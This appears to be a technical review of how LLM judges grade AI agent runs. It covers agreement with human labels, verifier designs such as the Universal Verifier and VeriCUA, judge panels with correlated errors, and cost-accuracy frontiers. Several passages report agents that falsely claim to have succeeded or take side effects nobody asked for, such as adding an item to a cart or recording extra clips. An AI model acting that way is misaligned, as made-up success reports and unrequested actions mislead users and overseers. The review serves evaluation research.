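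The effect of run length is harder to establish. In *AgentRewardBench*, the GPT-4o judge had a precision of 95% on WorkArena, a set of basic office-software tasks, and 63% on WorkArena++, which has longer tasks in the same software. However, the agents rarely succeeded on WorkArena++, and a low success rate lowers precision even if the judge's error rates stay the same. In *iOSWorld*, agreement was 88% on tasks in a single app and 91% on tasks across several apps, which took more than twice as many steps. Those runs were at most 50 steps long, and none of the validation sets resembles the long desktop runs in *OSWorld-Pro*.

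Agreement also varies by annotator. The judge's kappa with the four *iOSWorld* annotators ranged from 0.64 to 0.92, though some of this variation may come from the runs, since each annotator graded different ones. In most of these studies, "expert" means someone who knows AI agents well, not a specialist in the subject of the task.

### The human ceiling

Researchers usually test whether an automated grader agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. But they often compare the grader with a pooled label, such as a majority vote or an average, while comparing people with other individuals. Pooling removes some of the individual mistakes, so the pooled label is easier to match than one person's label.

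Suppose that each of three people misjudges 10% of runs, independently of the others. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. An automated judge that also misjudges 10% of runs independently matches the majority in 0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 87.8% of cases. The judge is only as accurate as each person, but its agreement rate is almost six points higher. A judge that misjudges 16% of runs would match the majority 82% of the time and so appear as accurate as people who misjudge 10%.

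A matched human baseline removes this advantage. The researcher holds out one rater, pools the others' labels and measures how well the held-out rater agrees with the pooled label. Repeating this for every rater gives a human score comparable to the judge's. In the example, a fourth person with the same 10% error rate would match the majority of the other three 87.8% of the time, the same rate as the judge.

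He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied this method to three sets of human ratings from software engineering, covering code summaries, commit messages (the notes that programmers attach to their changes) and code readability. None of the sets contains agent runs, but the statistical problem is the same. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also handles ordered scales and more than two raters.

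| Ratings and judge | Raters with one another | Judge with pooled label | Held-out rater with pooled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the commit message explain why? (GPT-4) | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| The same, for the half with most disagreement | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Does the commit message say what changed? (GPT-4) | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Is the code readable? (Mistral Large) | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

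On the first question, GPT-4 seems better than people, scoring 0.75 against their 0.69, but a held-out rater reaches 0.78. The readability judge's apparent lead also disappears against a held-out rater, although the remaining gap is not statistically significant with 124 code snippets. Newer models did not change these results much. On whether a message explains why, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64, below both GPT-4 and the held-out raters. The main exceptions were two systems that combine several judgements, which were statistically indistinguishable from people on readability.

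Even a matched baseline can mislead on disputed items. Researchers classify an item as disputed because its raters disagreed, so agreement between those raters is bound to be low. The selection doesn't depend on the judge's ratings, so it doesn't put the judge at the same disadvantage. On disputed code summaries rated for how well they covered the content, GPT-4-turbo beat the matched baseline by 0.43. He et al. then put a held-out human in the judge's place and used the remaining two raters to determine which summaries were disputed. The human beat the baseline by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python code, while GPT-4-turbo beat it by only 0.26 and 0.30 in the same test.

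For cases where a single score is necessary, the study proposes human-ceiling agreement:

HCA = Σ w × (D_random − D_judge) / Σ w × (D_random − D_human)

Each D is the average distance between the individual human ratings of an item and the score given by a random scorer, the judge or another human. The random scorer draws from the overall distribution of ratings. The weight w is D_random − D_human, or zero if that is negative, so items on which people agree count most. A score of 0 means the judge is no better than random, and 1 means it is as close to the human ratings as another person is. For example, if three people all give an item 5 out of 5, the judge gives it 4, and all five scores are equally common overall, the distances are 2 for the random scorer, 1 for the judge and 0 for another human. The HCA for that item alone is (2 − 1) / (2 − 0) = 0.5.

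The agent studies have the same mismatch. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the Claude judge's 86% is agreement with the majority of three experts, while the experts' 89.3% is agreement between two individuals. The experts' figure implies that they split on 16 of the 100 runs, because each split produces two disagreements among three pairs: 1 − 0.16 × 2/3 = 0.893. If the judge's 14 disagreements with the majority were spread evenly over split and unanimous runs, it agreed with an individual expert only about 82% of the time, seven points less than another expert would. If all 14 were on split runs, the figure would be 90%, and the judge would be as good as an expert by this measure. The published totals don't show how the 14 were distributed.

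The *ClawTrack* comparison of 0.85 with 0.87 has this problem too, since the judge was measured against the average of three people. So does the comparison by Rosset and colleagues, which used a human majority. *iOSWorld* is different because each run had only one annotator. One person's labels are noisier than a panel's, so the judge's kappa of 0.77 may understate how well it would do against a panel. Publishing every annotator's labels, as He and colleagues recommend, could resolve most of these questions.

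### Specialist subjects

For subjects that require specialist knowledge, the best evidence here concerns written answers rather than agent runs. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of prompting LLM judges on four expert-graded collections: argumentative essays, long biology answers, a second set of biology tasks, and responses to attempts to elicit harmful content. The report describes the second biology set as agentic, but the judges graded the text of a response rather than a record of actions.

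The most accurate method was also the simplest, a single prompt containing the full rubric. On average, its scores were 9 to 25 percentage points closer to the expert's on the normalised scale than those of the baseline autograders. In a small pilot, it was at least as close to the expert scores as nonexpert human graders were, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

That is a good reason to replace nonexpert graders, which the report suggests doing. It is a weaker reason to replace experts, because the pilot did not measure how closely two experts would agree. Dev and colleagues advise benchmark developers to validate an automated judge against domain experts before using it. Agent runs add difficulties that written answers don't have, such as actions whose effects never appear in the final response.

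### Judges and agents from the same family

A judge may favour agents built on models from its own developer, perhaps because they share its style or its mistakes. Jang and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4 Mini does this by having Gemini 3 Flash regrade about 510 runs by two OpenAI agents. If the OpenAI judge were favouring these agents, the Gemini judge should have passed fewer of their runs, but it passed more in all four settings, by an average of three points. The Gemini judge passed fewer of the Claude Opus runs than the OpenAI judge did (35.2% against 39.1%), so it isn't simply more lenient.

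Ma and colleagues regraded all runs by ten agents with Claude, Gemini and Qwen judges. The Qwen judge favoured agents from its own model family, but the Claude judge did not. The Qwen judge scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher than the Gemini judge did, but other agents only 1.3 points higher. The Claude judge scored both Claude agents and other agents about four points lower than the Gemini judge did.

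The Qwen judge probably favours Qwen agents. Part of the effect could come from general leniency, because several of the Qwen agents are small models that fail often, which gives a lenient judge more failures to pass. But the Claude judge gave Qwen 3.5-9B and GLM 4.6V, a model from another developer, the same success rate of 19.0%. Switching from the Gemini judge to the Qwen judge raised the Qwen agent's rate by 5.9 points and left GLM's unchanged. Only human labels for both agents could confirm the favouritism.

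### Which errors matter for which use

In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the best judge depends on the purpose. The Qwen judge has the highest kappa. The Claude judge is better for selecting training data, because 94% of the runs it passes are real successes, compared with 80% for Qwen. The Gemini judge comes closest to the overall success rate. It passes 46 runs where the experts passed 44, because it wrongly passes nine runs and wrongly fails seven, and these errors nearly cancel out. The Claude and Qwen judges' estimates of the success rate would be 34% and 51%.

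Lenient grading inflates success rates and strict grading lowers them. Ma and colleagues say their published rates are probably too low because their grader is strict. The *iOSWorld* judge appears to have little overall bias on the Opus runs. It passed 50 of the 128, wrongly passing six and wrongly failing eight, which implies that the annotators passed 52, or 40.6%. However, the paper also gives the human pass rate as 35.2%, which is inconsistent with those counts and would make the judge look lenient.

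Errors that differ between agents can change their ranking, as these success rates on WebArena from *AgentRewardBench* show.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, but both automated graders put Qwen ahead, so anyone relying on their agreement would have got the ranking wrong. The judge overestimated Qwen by 19 points and GPT-4o by only eight. Bias toward its own model family can't be the reason, since the judge was GPT-4o itself. The rule-based grader underestimated both agents, but GPT-4o by much more.

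Rankings have been more stable with newer judges. The three judges that Ma and colleagues compared put the ten agents in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.95 and 0.99. The gaps between the agents' scores varied more from judge to judge. The Claude judge put GPT-5.4 ahead of Qwen 3.5-27B by 6.6 points, but the Qwen judge scored the two level. A validation set from one agent can't show whether a judge makes different errors on another, so anyone choosing between two similar agents should have people grade a sample of runs from both.

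## What improves a grader: design, stronger models and panels

A developer whose judge makes too many errors can redesign the grading procedure, switch to a stronger model or combine several judges. On agent runs, redesign has brought some of the largest gains, mostly by giving the model better evidence. A stronger model sometimes only replaces one kind of error with another. Panels help less than their size suggests, because different language models tend to make the same mistakes.

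### The Universal Verifier

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built at Microsoft to grade web tasks, works in stages:

1. A model writes the rubric from the user's instruction alone, before it sees the run. In early versions one call both wrote and scored the rubric, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.
2. The model scores the rubric using only the agent's text and actions.
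3. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion.
4. For each criterion, it takes the most relevant screenshots and extracts the evidence in them.
5. It drops criteria whose conditions did not apply, and notes where the screenshots contradict an assumption in the rubric.
6. It scores the rubric again with this evidence, which overrides the agent's claims. A gap between the two scores can reveal a claim that the agent made up.
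7. A separate pass looks for side effects that the user didn't ask for. One agent had to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, and it also put the sensor in the cart.
8. A final call gives the outcome verdict.

One run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls. Of these, 47 were for rating the screenshots and can run in parallel on a smaller model.

Later stages can't easily repair a bad rubric. In one task, an agent had to find a concert on Eventbrite and then songs by its performers on Spotify. An older rubric also asked for ticket information and links, which the user had not requested, so the agent got 5 of 9 points and failed. Without those criteria it got 5 of 6 and passed. The newer rubrics also avoid penalising one mistake twice. In another task, an agent had to find the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest surname, and it chose Timberlake instead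 of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for the choice, but not for the net worth it then reported. The team informally estimated that rubric design alone produced about half of the improvement in kappa.

Matching screenshots to criteria helps when the decisive detail appears only briefly. One agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. A judge could miss this discrepancy if it sees only the last few screenshots, or if it sees all of them at once. Still, a judge can also work without splitting up the run. After trying many alternatives for OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues settled on a judge that grades the whole trajectory in a single request.

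The design work took an expert three weeks and 32 experiments, and the prompts run to about 2,000 lines. At 40 hours a week and $100 an hour, the set-up cost is $12,000, though other developers can reuse the result. An AI coding agent that started from blank prompts finished a version in about a day, but the kappa for that version levelled off at around 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for the expert's. The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording, while the expert's largest gains came from general rules, such as separating nitpicks from critical failures.

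### How well it agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, their own collection of human-labelled runs, all from one small agent, Fara-7B. In-house annotators labelled 140 runs, and annotators from an outside firm, Browserbase, labelled another 106. The table compares the verifier's outcome verdicts with those of two older graders. WebVoyager's evaluator gives a model the screenshots and the final answer, while WebJudge first selects the screenshots that seem relevant to the task.

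| Grader and model | Kappa, 140 runs | False positive rate | False negative rate | Kappa, 106 runs | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
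| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The Universal Verifier almost never passes a failed run, but it rejects nearly a third of the successful ones. The published rates imply that the annotators passed 81 of the 140 runs (58%) and the verifier about 56 (40%). It is therefore a good filter for training data but would badly underestimate this agent's success rate.

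The figures for the 140 runs are probably too favourable. The expert developed the verifier on these same runs, and the annotators followed guidelines that the verifier's designers had written. Some of those guidelines are debatable. For example, they allow an agent to round $5.95 to $6, but not to buy a warranty that nobody requested. When the team applied the guidelines to 30 runs that the experts in AgentRewardBench had passed, it judged eight to be failures. The verifier and the annotators may therefore agree partly because they share rules that other experts would not accept.

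For the 106 runs, the kappa of 0.58 compares the verifier with labels that the annotators gave after reading its verdict and reasoning, which led them to change 16.6% of their outcome verdicts. Against their original labels, its kappa was only 0.39 and its false negative rate was 0.62. The published rates imply that the share of runs the annotators passed fell from about 28% to 17%. Some of these changes corrected real oversights. One annotator had passed an agent that set all the right filters for a used Porsche 911 but chose a car that was not the cheapest listed. But the annotators never saw the older graders' reasoning, so the revised labels favour the Universal Verifier in the comparison.

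### Letting the judge look for evidence

The Universal Verifier can use only what the recording contains. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader from Google and the University of Hong Kong that can also inspect the machine after the agent has finished. It keeps a list of unresolved requirements and chooses what to check next, such as a screenshot, a file or a database. It can use the agent's statement that it finished a step to decide where to look, but not to mark a requirement as met. If the evidence is inconclusive, the grader can decline to give a verdict.

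Access to files and app data helped VeriCUA a great deal on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks. With only the interface, it reached a verdict on 45% of runs and agreed with the benchmark's own checks on 77%, counting undecided runs as failures. With the additional access, it decided 82% of runs and agreed on 90.5%, with no additional false positives. A single-call judge agreed on 78.4%. In one run, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. The single-call judge passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media storage.

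The two teams disagree about when to write the rubric. Rosset and colleagues hide the run from the model writing the rubric so that it can't fit the criteria to what the agent did. VeriCUA inspects the machine or the recording first, because a rubric written without that context may assume files or screens that the app doesn't have. To limit bias, VeriCUA requires every mandatory criterion to follow from the user's instruction. Neither team tested the two approaches against each other, and the better choice may depend on how unfamiliar the software is.

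VeriCUA's advantage is much smaller on recorded runs. Using Gemini 3 Flash, it correctly judged 87.2% of the 1,019 human-labelled runs in *OSReward*. One single-call judge with the same model scored 82.2%, but another, with a different prompt and more screenshots, scored 87.0%. On the 284 hardest runs, VeriCUA scored 70.4% and the better single-call judge 57.0%, but in balanced accuracy VeriCUA led by only 68.3% to 65.2%. Most of these runs are failures, so much of its lead in plain accuracy seems to come from being stricter.

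### A stronger model

Upgrading the older web graders to GPT-5.2 made them stricter too. On the 140 runs, the WebVoyager evaluator's false positives fell from about 27 to 6, but its false negatives rose from about 19 to 36, so its total errors fell only from 46 to 42. WebJudge's false positives fell from 13 to 4 and its false negatives rose from 27 to 46, which raised its total from 40 to 50. A more capable model may detect more small faults but fail to distinguish the ones that matter to the user. That would explain why a rule about nitpicks helped the Universal Verifier so much.

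The published results allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of upgrade on these runs. The kappas for the Universal Verifier come from a test of different models, so the GPT-5.2 figure differs slightly from the 0.64 above.

| Kappa on the 140 runs | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's evaluator | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Universal Verifier | 0.53 | 0.68 |

The better model added 0.12 to 0.15, and the better design added 0.22 to 0.25. But the better design used dozens of calls instead of one, so the two weren't compared at equal cost. Within the Universal Verifier, o3 and GPT-5 both scored 0.72 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.70. Repeated trials with identical prompts ranged from 0.64 to 0.71, so the differences among these newer models may be noise.

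A strong model can also make up for a simple design. In a single call, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7% on the hardest *OSReward* runs and 89.7% on the full set, compared with 70.4% and 87.2% for VeriCUA with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. On these recordings, VeriCUA used roughly 350,000 tokens per run, about 30 times the average for three simpler judges. If Opus uses about as many tokens as those judges, it would be cheaper than VeriCUA unless it costs more than 30 times as much per token as Flash. On the hardest runs, replacing Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised VeriCUA's accuracy by 2.7 points but lowered the accuracy of a judge with a fixed checklist by 0.7 points.

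Grading some written answers may not require a strong model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) compared cheap open-weight models with frontier models as judges of 200 olympiad proofs, which human experts had scored from 0 to 7. A proof passed if it scored at least 6. Each judge saw the problem, the proof and a correct reference solution.

| Judge | Pass/fail agreement with humans | Kappa | Rank correlation with human scores | Cost per proof |
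|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | 0.62 | $0.0016 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | 0.66 | $0.0035 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | 0.57 | 0.68 | $0.0036 |
| Majority vote of these three | 85.5% | 0.67 | 0.65 | $0.0087 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default reasoning | 84.0% | 0.66 | 0.71 | $0.035 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | 0.72 | $0.162 |

GPT-OSS and DeepSeek were statistically no worse than either frontier model on pass/fail verdicts, within a margin of five points. GPT-OSS cost about a hundredth as much as Opus. The frontier models ranked the proofs by quality better, so they seem safer where the score itself matters, though that gap may be due to chance in the sample. On all 1,000 proofs in the benchmark, the cheap models' rank correlations rose to between 0.70 and 0.74, and Grayzel did not run the frontier models on the full set.

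Raising Gemini's reasoning effort quadrupled its cost without changing its agreement. On a separate sample, however, GPT-OSS's agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting.

These results may not carry over to agent runs, because the judges had a reference solution, which makes grading much easier, and all the evidence was in the text they were given. Grayzel cites a study without reference solutions in which cheap judges were about 10% less accurate than frontier ones. *OSReward* tested 27 models on agent runs and found that the affordable open ones were far less accurate. It then trained two small judges, of 9 and 35 billion parameters, on about 100,000 labelled judgements. These came closest to the frontier judges' accuracy at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost. A developer who grades very large numbers of runs may therefore get better value from training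 a judge than from renting a larger one.

### Why votes overlap

Suppose that three judges are each right on 80% of runs and make their errors independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The vote gains almost ten points. Now suppose that on a random 40% of runs all three give the same verdict, because they rely on the same misleading screen or share a habit of interpretation, and that this verdict is right 80% of the time. On the other 60% they still err independently. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then 0.4, and the accuracy of the vote is

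0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.896 = 0.858

The panel has lost more than a third of its gain in accuracy. If the judges always gave the same verdict, the panel would cost three times as much as one judge and be no more accurate.

Voting can even reduce accuracy when one judge is better than the others. Suppose one of the three judges is replaced with one that is right 90% of the time, while the other two are right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right in 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²) + 0.1 × 0.8² = 92.8% of cases. But if the two weaker judges share a single verdict on 40% of runs and err independently on the rest, they decide the vote on that 40%. The panel's accuracy is then 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.928 = 87.7%, and the developer would do better to use the best judge alone.

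Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much real judges overlap. The formula, borrowed from survey sampling, is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.39 = 2.6.

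The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the same judges erred independently. The many ambiguous pairs explain only part of this gap. Even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges were only as informative as 2.7 independent votes. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

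Evidence is mixed on how much it helps to choose models from different developers. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels, found a larger difference, 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel was more accurate than any single member.

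All of these correlations come from written material. Judges of agent runs may well have the same problem, because the 27 judges in *OSReward* all tended to believe agents that wrongly reported success.

### Panels in practice

Majority votes have rarely beaten the best single judge by a meaningful margin on written material. The last four rows of this table come from Kohli, who also tested a set of preferences between chatbot answers.

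| Material | Judges | Majority vote | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 proofs (Grayzel) | 3 | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| 1,000 proofs (Grayzel) | 3 | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choice between two explanations | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Preferences between answers | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to panels, because a developer needs human labels to know which single judge is best. GPT-OSS led on Grayzel's 200 proofs, DeepSeek on the full 1,000 and Gemma on a second benchmark. GPT-OSS also had a lucky first run on the 200 proofs. Over four runs it averaged 85.1%, below the panel's 87.4%, though DeepSeek averaged 88.1%. A panel can therefore protect a developer from relying on a weaker judge, even if the best single judge is more accurate than the panel.

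Changing the voting rule can be more useful than adding judges to a panel. On the 1,000 proofs, a majority vote had a precision of 74% and a recall of 91%. Requiring all three judges to pass a proof raised precision to 86% and lowered recall to 78%, with no loss in overall agreement, which would suit a developer who is selecting training data. Running one model several times may provide most of the benefit. When Grayzel ran GPT-OSS three times and passed only the proofs it passed every time, its agreement rose from an average of 85.1% to 88.8%.

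Unanimity also indicates which verdicts to trust. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), five judges assessed how agents handled risk, and each was right on 63% to 74% of the trajectories. All five agreed on 86 of the 243 trajectories, and those verdicts were right 97.7% of the time. On the 140 where only a majority agreed, the best single judge was right 60.7% of the time. Shared errors make unanimity less reliable, too. In Kohli's first set of sentence pairs, unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, a rate that would have been almost impossible if the judges' errors were independent.

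*AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a panel of very small models could replace a panel of large ones. Agents built on four frontier models attempted 75 tasks, mostly in science and mathematics, and produced 245 usable submissions. The two panels, of five open-weight models each, graded the submissions against the same criteria. The judges read the submissions, not the records of how the agents worked.

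The compact panel, made up of models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, cost $0.0019 per criterion, compared with $0.064 for the large panel. This is a 97% saving, although the paper's abstract implies about 95%. The two panels reached the same majority decision on 84% of criteria on average. The compact panel split three to two on 31% of criteria, compared with 9% for the large panel.

Combining the criteria removed many of these differences, and the two panels gave the same score on 70% to 87% of tasks. The remaining disagreements could still change a comparison between agents. The large panel scored the Gemini agent at 49.6% and the Claude Opus agent at 34.1%, while the compact panel gave them 37.3% and 31.4%, which reduced the gap from 15.5 points to 5.9. Looram and colleagues had no human labels, so they could not tell which panel was more accurate. They recommend large panels for high-stakes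 decisions and regard compact ones as candidates for fast, routine work.

This is consistent with Grayzel's success with cheap judges. GPT-OSS-120B, the cheapest judge in the proof study, was also on the expensive panel here. Models of that size may be good enough for many grading tasks where much smaller ones are not.

Panels may work better if their members use different evidence. On a set of difficult phone runs, Sun and colleagues found that combining several VeriCUA passes that read files and app data gave only a modest gain over the best single pass. Adding a pass that also used images raised agreement with the benchmark to 87%, and including the image pass still helped when the total number of passes stayed the same.

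### Repeated scores and one-sentence criteria

Asking one judge to score the same answer several times is simpler than building a panel. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* tested repeated scoring on 1,753 short written examples. The judge scored four answers to each question from 1 to 10, and was counted as right only if the best answer scored higher than the other three. The study also tested adding one sentence to the prompt about what matters in the question's category, such as valid reasoning and a correct final answer for mathematics. Costs are relative to a single round of scoring with GPT-5.4.

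| Judge | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score per answer | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a one-sentence criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4, average of eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| The same, with a criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight scores and a criterion | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight scores and a criterion | 85.8% | 1.3 |

The extra sentence costs almost nothing. Small models with repeated scoring matched or beat the large model at about a quarter of the price, and averaging three scores gave most of the improvement that averaging eight did. Showing the judge a scored example didn't help once it was averaging eight scores, and sending uncertain cases to a larger model wasn't worth the extra cost in this test.

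Repeated scoring probably helps less with a yes-or-no verdict on an agent run than it did with the written examples. With one score per answer, 20.4% of those examples ended in a tie, which counted as an error. Averaging eight scores cut ties to 4.5%, so much of the improvement came from breaking ties. A judge can also miss the same evidence in an agent run every time. Sun and colleagues ran a single-call judge ten times per run, which raised its accuracy only from 82.2% to 83.5% on *OSReward* and from 57.4% to 58.5% on the hardest runs. With a matched budget, VeriCUA scored 86.4% and 68.7%.

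## When to report a Pareto frontier

Often one grader is cheaper and another is more accurate. A Pareto frontier shows this choice by omitting any grader that a rival beats on cost or accuracy and at least matches on the other. It suits published comparisons because their readers have different budgets. A developer who knows what a wrong verdict costs, or how accurate the grader has to be, can pick a single grader.

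### Finding the frontier

One grader dominates another if it costs no more, is at least as accurate, and is better on at least one of the two. The Pareto frontier is the set of graders that no other grader dominates. In PaperBench's test of judges, for example, o3-mini cost less than o1-mini and GPT-4o and had a higher F1 than either, so it dominates both. It does not dominate o1, which cost far more but scored slightly higher.

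Finding the frontier takes one sort and one pass through the list:

1. Sort the graders from cheapest to most expensive. If two cost the same, put the more accurate one first.
2. Keep the first grader and note its accuracy.
3. Go down the list and keep a grader only if it is more accurate than the best one so far. Its accuracy then becomes the new best.

A grader that merely equals the best so far drops out, because a cheaper one does just as well.

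### Frontiers for agents

Most Pareto frontiers in research on AI agents compare agents, not graders. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argued for reporting them because an agent can often raise its accuracy just by calling a model many times, so a ranking on accuracy alone favours agents that spend more. They ran several coding agents five times each on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and plotted mean accuracy against model fees. LATS, an elaborate agent that searches through alternative solutions, solved 88.0% of the problems for $134.50. A simple strategy called warming, which retries GPT-4 up to five times with increasing randomness, solved 93.2% for $2.45, so it dominates LATS.

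Another agent, LDB, solved 93.3% for $6.36. The sort-and-scan procedure would keep it on the frontier because it beat warming by 0.1 points. But LDB's five runs ranged from 92.1% to 94.5% and warming's from 92.1% to 93.9%, so spending the extra $3.91 may not have improved accuracy.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine models and nine benchmarks, using 21,730 agent runs that cost about $40,000. On average, fewer than a third of the models reached the frontier, and the most expensive model did so on only one benchmark. On Princeton University's *Online Mind2Web* page, part of the leaderboard, an agent based on Gemini 2.0 Flash and one based on o3 both succeed on 29% of web tasks, but the first cost $8.83 to run and the second $371.59. The model-ranking site Arena also offers a frontier view based on cost per task.

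In these plots, cost means the cost of running the agent, and accuracy means the agent's success rate. A frontier for graders instead plots the cost of grading against agreement with human labels. Grading mistakes can also distort the agent frontier, because a grader has to measure the agents' success rates.

If the grader has the same error rates on every agent and passes successes more often than failures, the agents keep their order and the same ones stay on the frontier. But the gaps between their measured success rates shrink, so each extra point of success looks more expensive than it is. The example judge from the first section shrinks gaps to 0.80 of their true size, so an improvement that costs $10 per point would appear to cost $12.50.

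When the grader's error rates differ between agents, the frontier can include the wrong agents. On WebArena, for example, the experts in AgentRewardBench ranked the GPT-4o agent above the Qwen2.5-VL agent, but the LLM judge reversed the order. If the GPT-4o agent also cost more to run, it would be on the frontier under the experts' verdicts but not under the judge's.

Grading errors have affected published results too. A 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues found that the developers of two agents had marked some failed tasks as correct. The opposite error appears on Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* site. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, but manual grading raised this to 95.5%. The next agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 62.2% and cost $68.33, compared with $87.16 for Opus. By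 the automatic scores, the extra $18.83 buys 15.6 points. With the manual score for Opus, it buys 33.3 points, but that comparison is unfair until someone regrades the Sonnet runs too.

### The OSWorld-Pro judges

OSWorld-Pro, which Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA published in September 2026, has some of the best data for a grader frontier. It contains 305 desktop runs, averaging 55 steps, with 2,814 subgoals and over 67,000 human labels. The labelling took 5 to 20 annotator hours per task and more than 5,000 hours in total, which would cost over $100,000 at $20 an hour.

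For every step, the annotators and the LLM judges identified which subgoal the step targets, whether that subgoal is feasible in this environment, whether the step makes progress towards it, and whether the step completes it. The judges were three OpenAI models, in order of size GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, each at six levels of reasoning effort. Grading the whole set cost between $9.53 and $249.60, or about $0.03 to $0.82 a run.

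Wang and colleagues report agreement with the human labels at three levels:

- The step-level score is the mean of the macro-F1 scores for the four questions.
- The subgoal-level score is the share of subgoals that the judge correctly classified as completed or not completed by the end of the run.
- The task-level score is one minus the average error in the share of subgoals completed. If the annotator counts six of nine subgoals as completed and the judge counts seven, the error for that run is 0.11. Mistakes in opposite directions within a run cancel out.

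The table lists the 18 settings by cost. Bold type marks the settings on the frontier for each measure, calculated from the published figures.

| Judge and reasoning effort | Cost, 305 runs | Step level | Subgoal level | Task level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, none | $9.53 | **71.0** | **84.3** | **86.7** |
| Luna, low | $9.66 | 70.6 | **88.5** | **89.0** |
| Luna, medium | $9.90 | **71.3** | 85.1 | 87.5 |
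| Luna, high | $11.28 | **72.9** | 84.0 | 84.9 |
| Luna, extra high | $13.11 | **74.5** | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| Luna, maximum | $15.45 | **75.7** | **91.2** | **89.6** |
| Terra, none | $95.36 | **77.2** | **91.5** | **91.3** |
| Terra, low | $97.74 | 75.6 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| Terra, medium | $98.89 | 76.2 | 89.6 | 90.7 |
| Terra, high | $103.44 | 77.1 | **92.2** | 91.3 |
| Terra, extra high | $114.51 | **79.3** | **92.6** | 90.9 |
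| Terra, maximum | $155.04 | **80.9** | **93.9** | **92.4** |
| Sol, none | $188.99 | 74.8 | 83.8 | 86.5 |
| Sol, low | $192.88 | 78.4 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| Sol, medium | $198.52 | 80.1 | 92.9 | **92.5** |
| Sol, high | $206.26 | **81.5** | 93.7 | **92.6** |
| Sol, extra high | $219.51 | **82.0** | 93.9 | **93.0** |
| Sol, maximum | $249.60 | 82.0 | **94.1** | 93.0 |
| Human | – | 95.4 | 95.6 | 96.0 |

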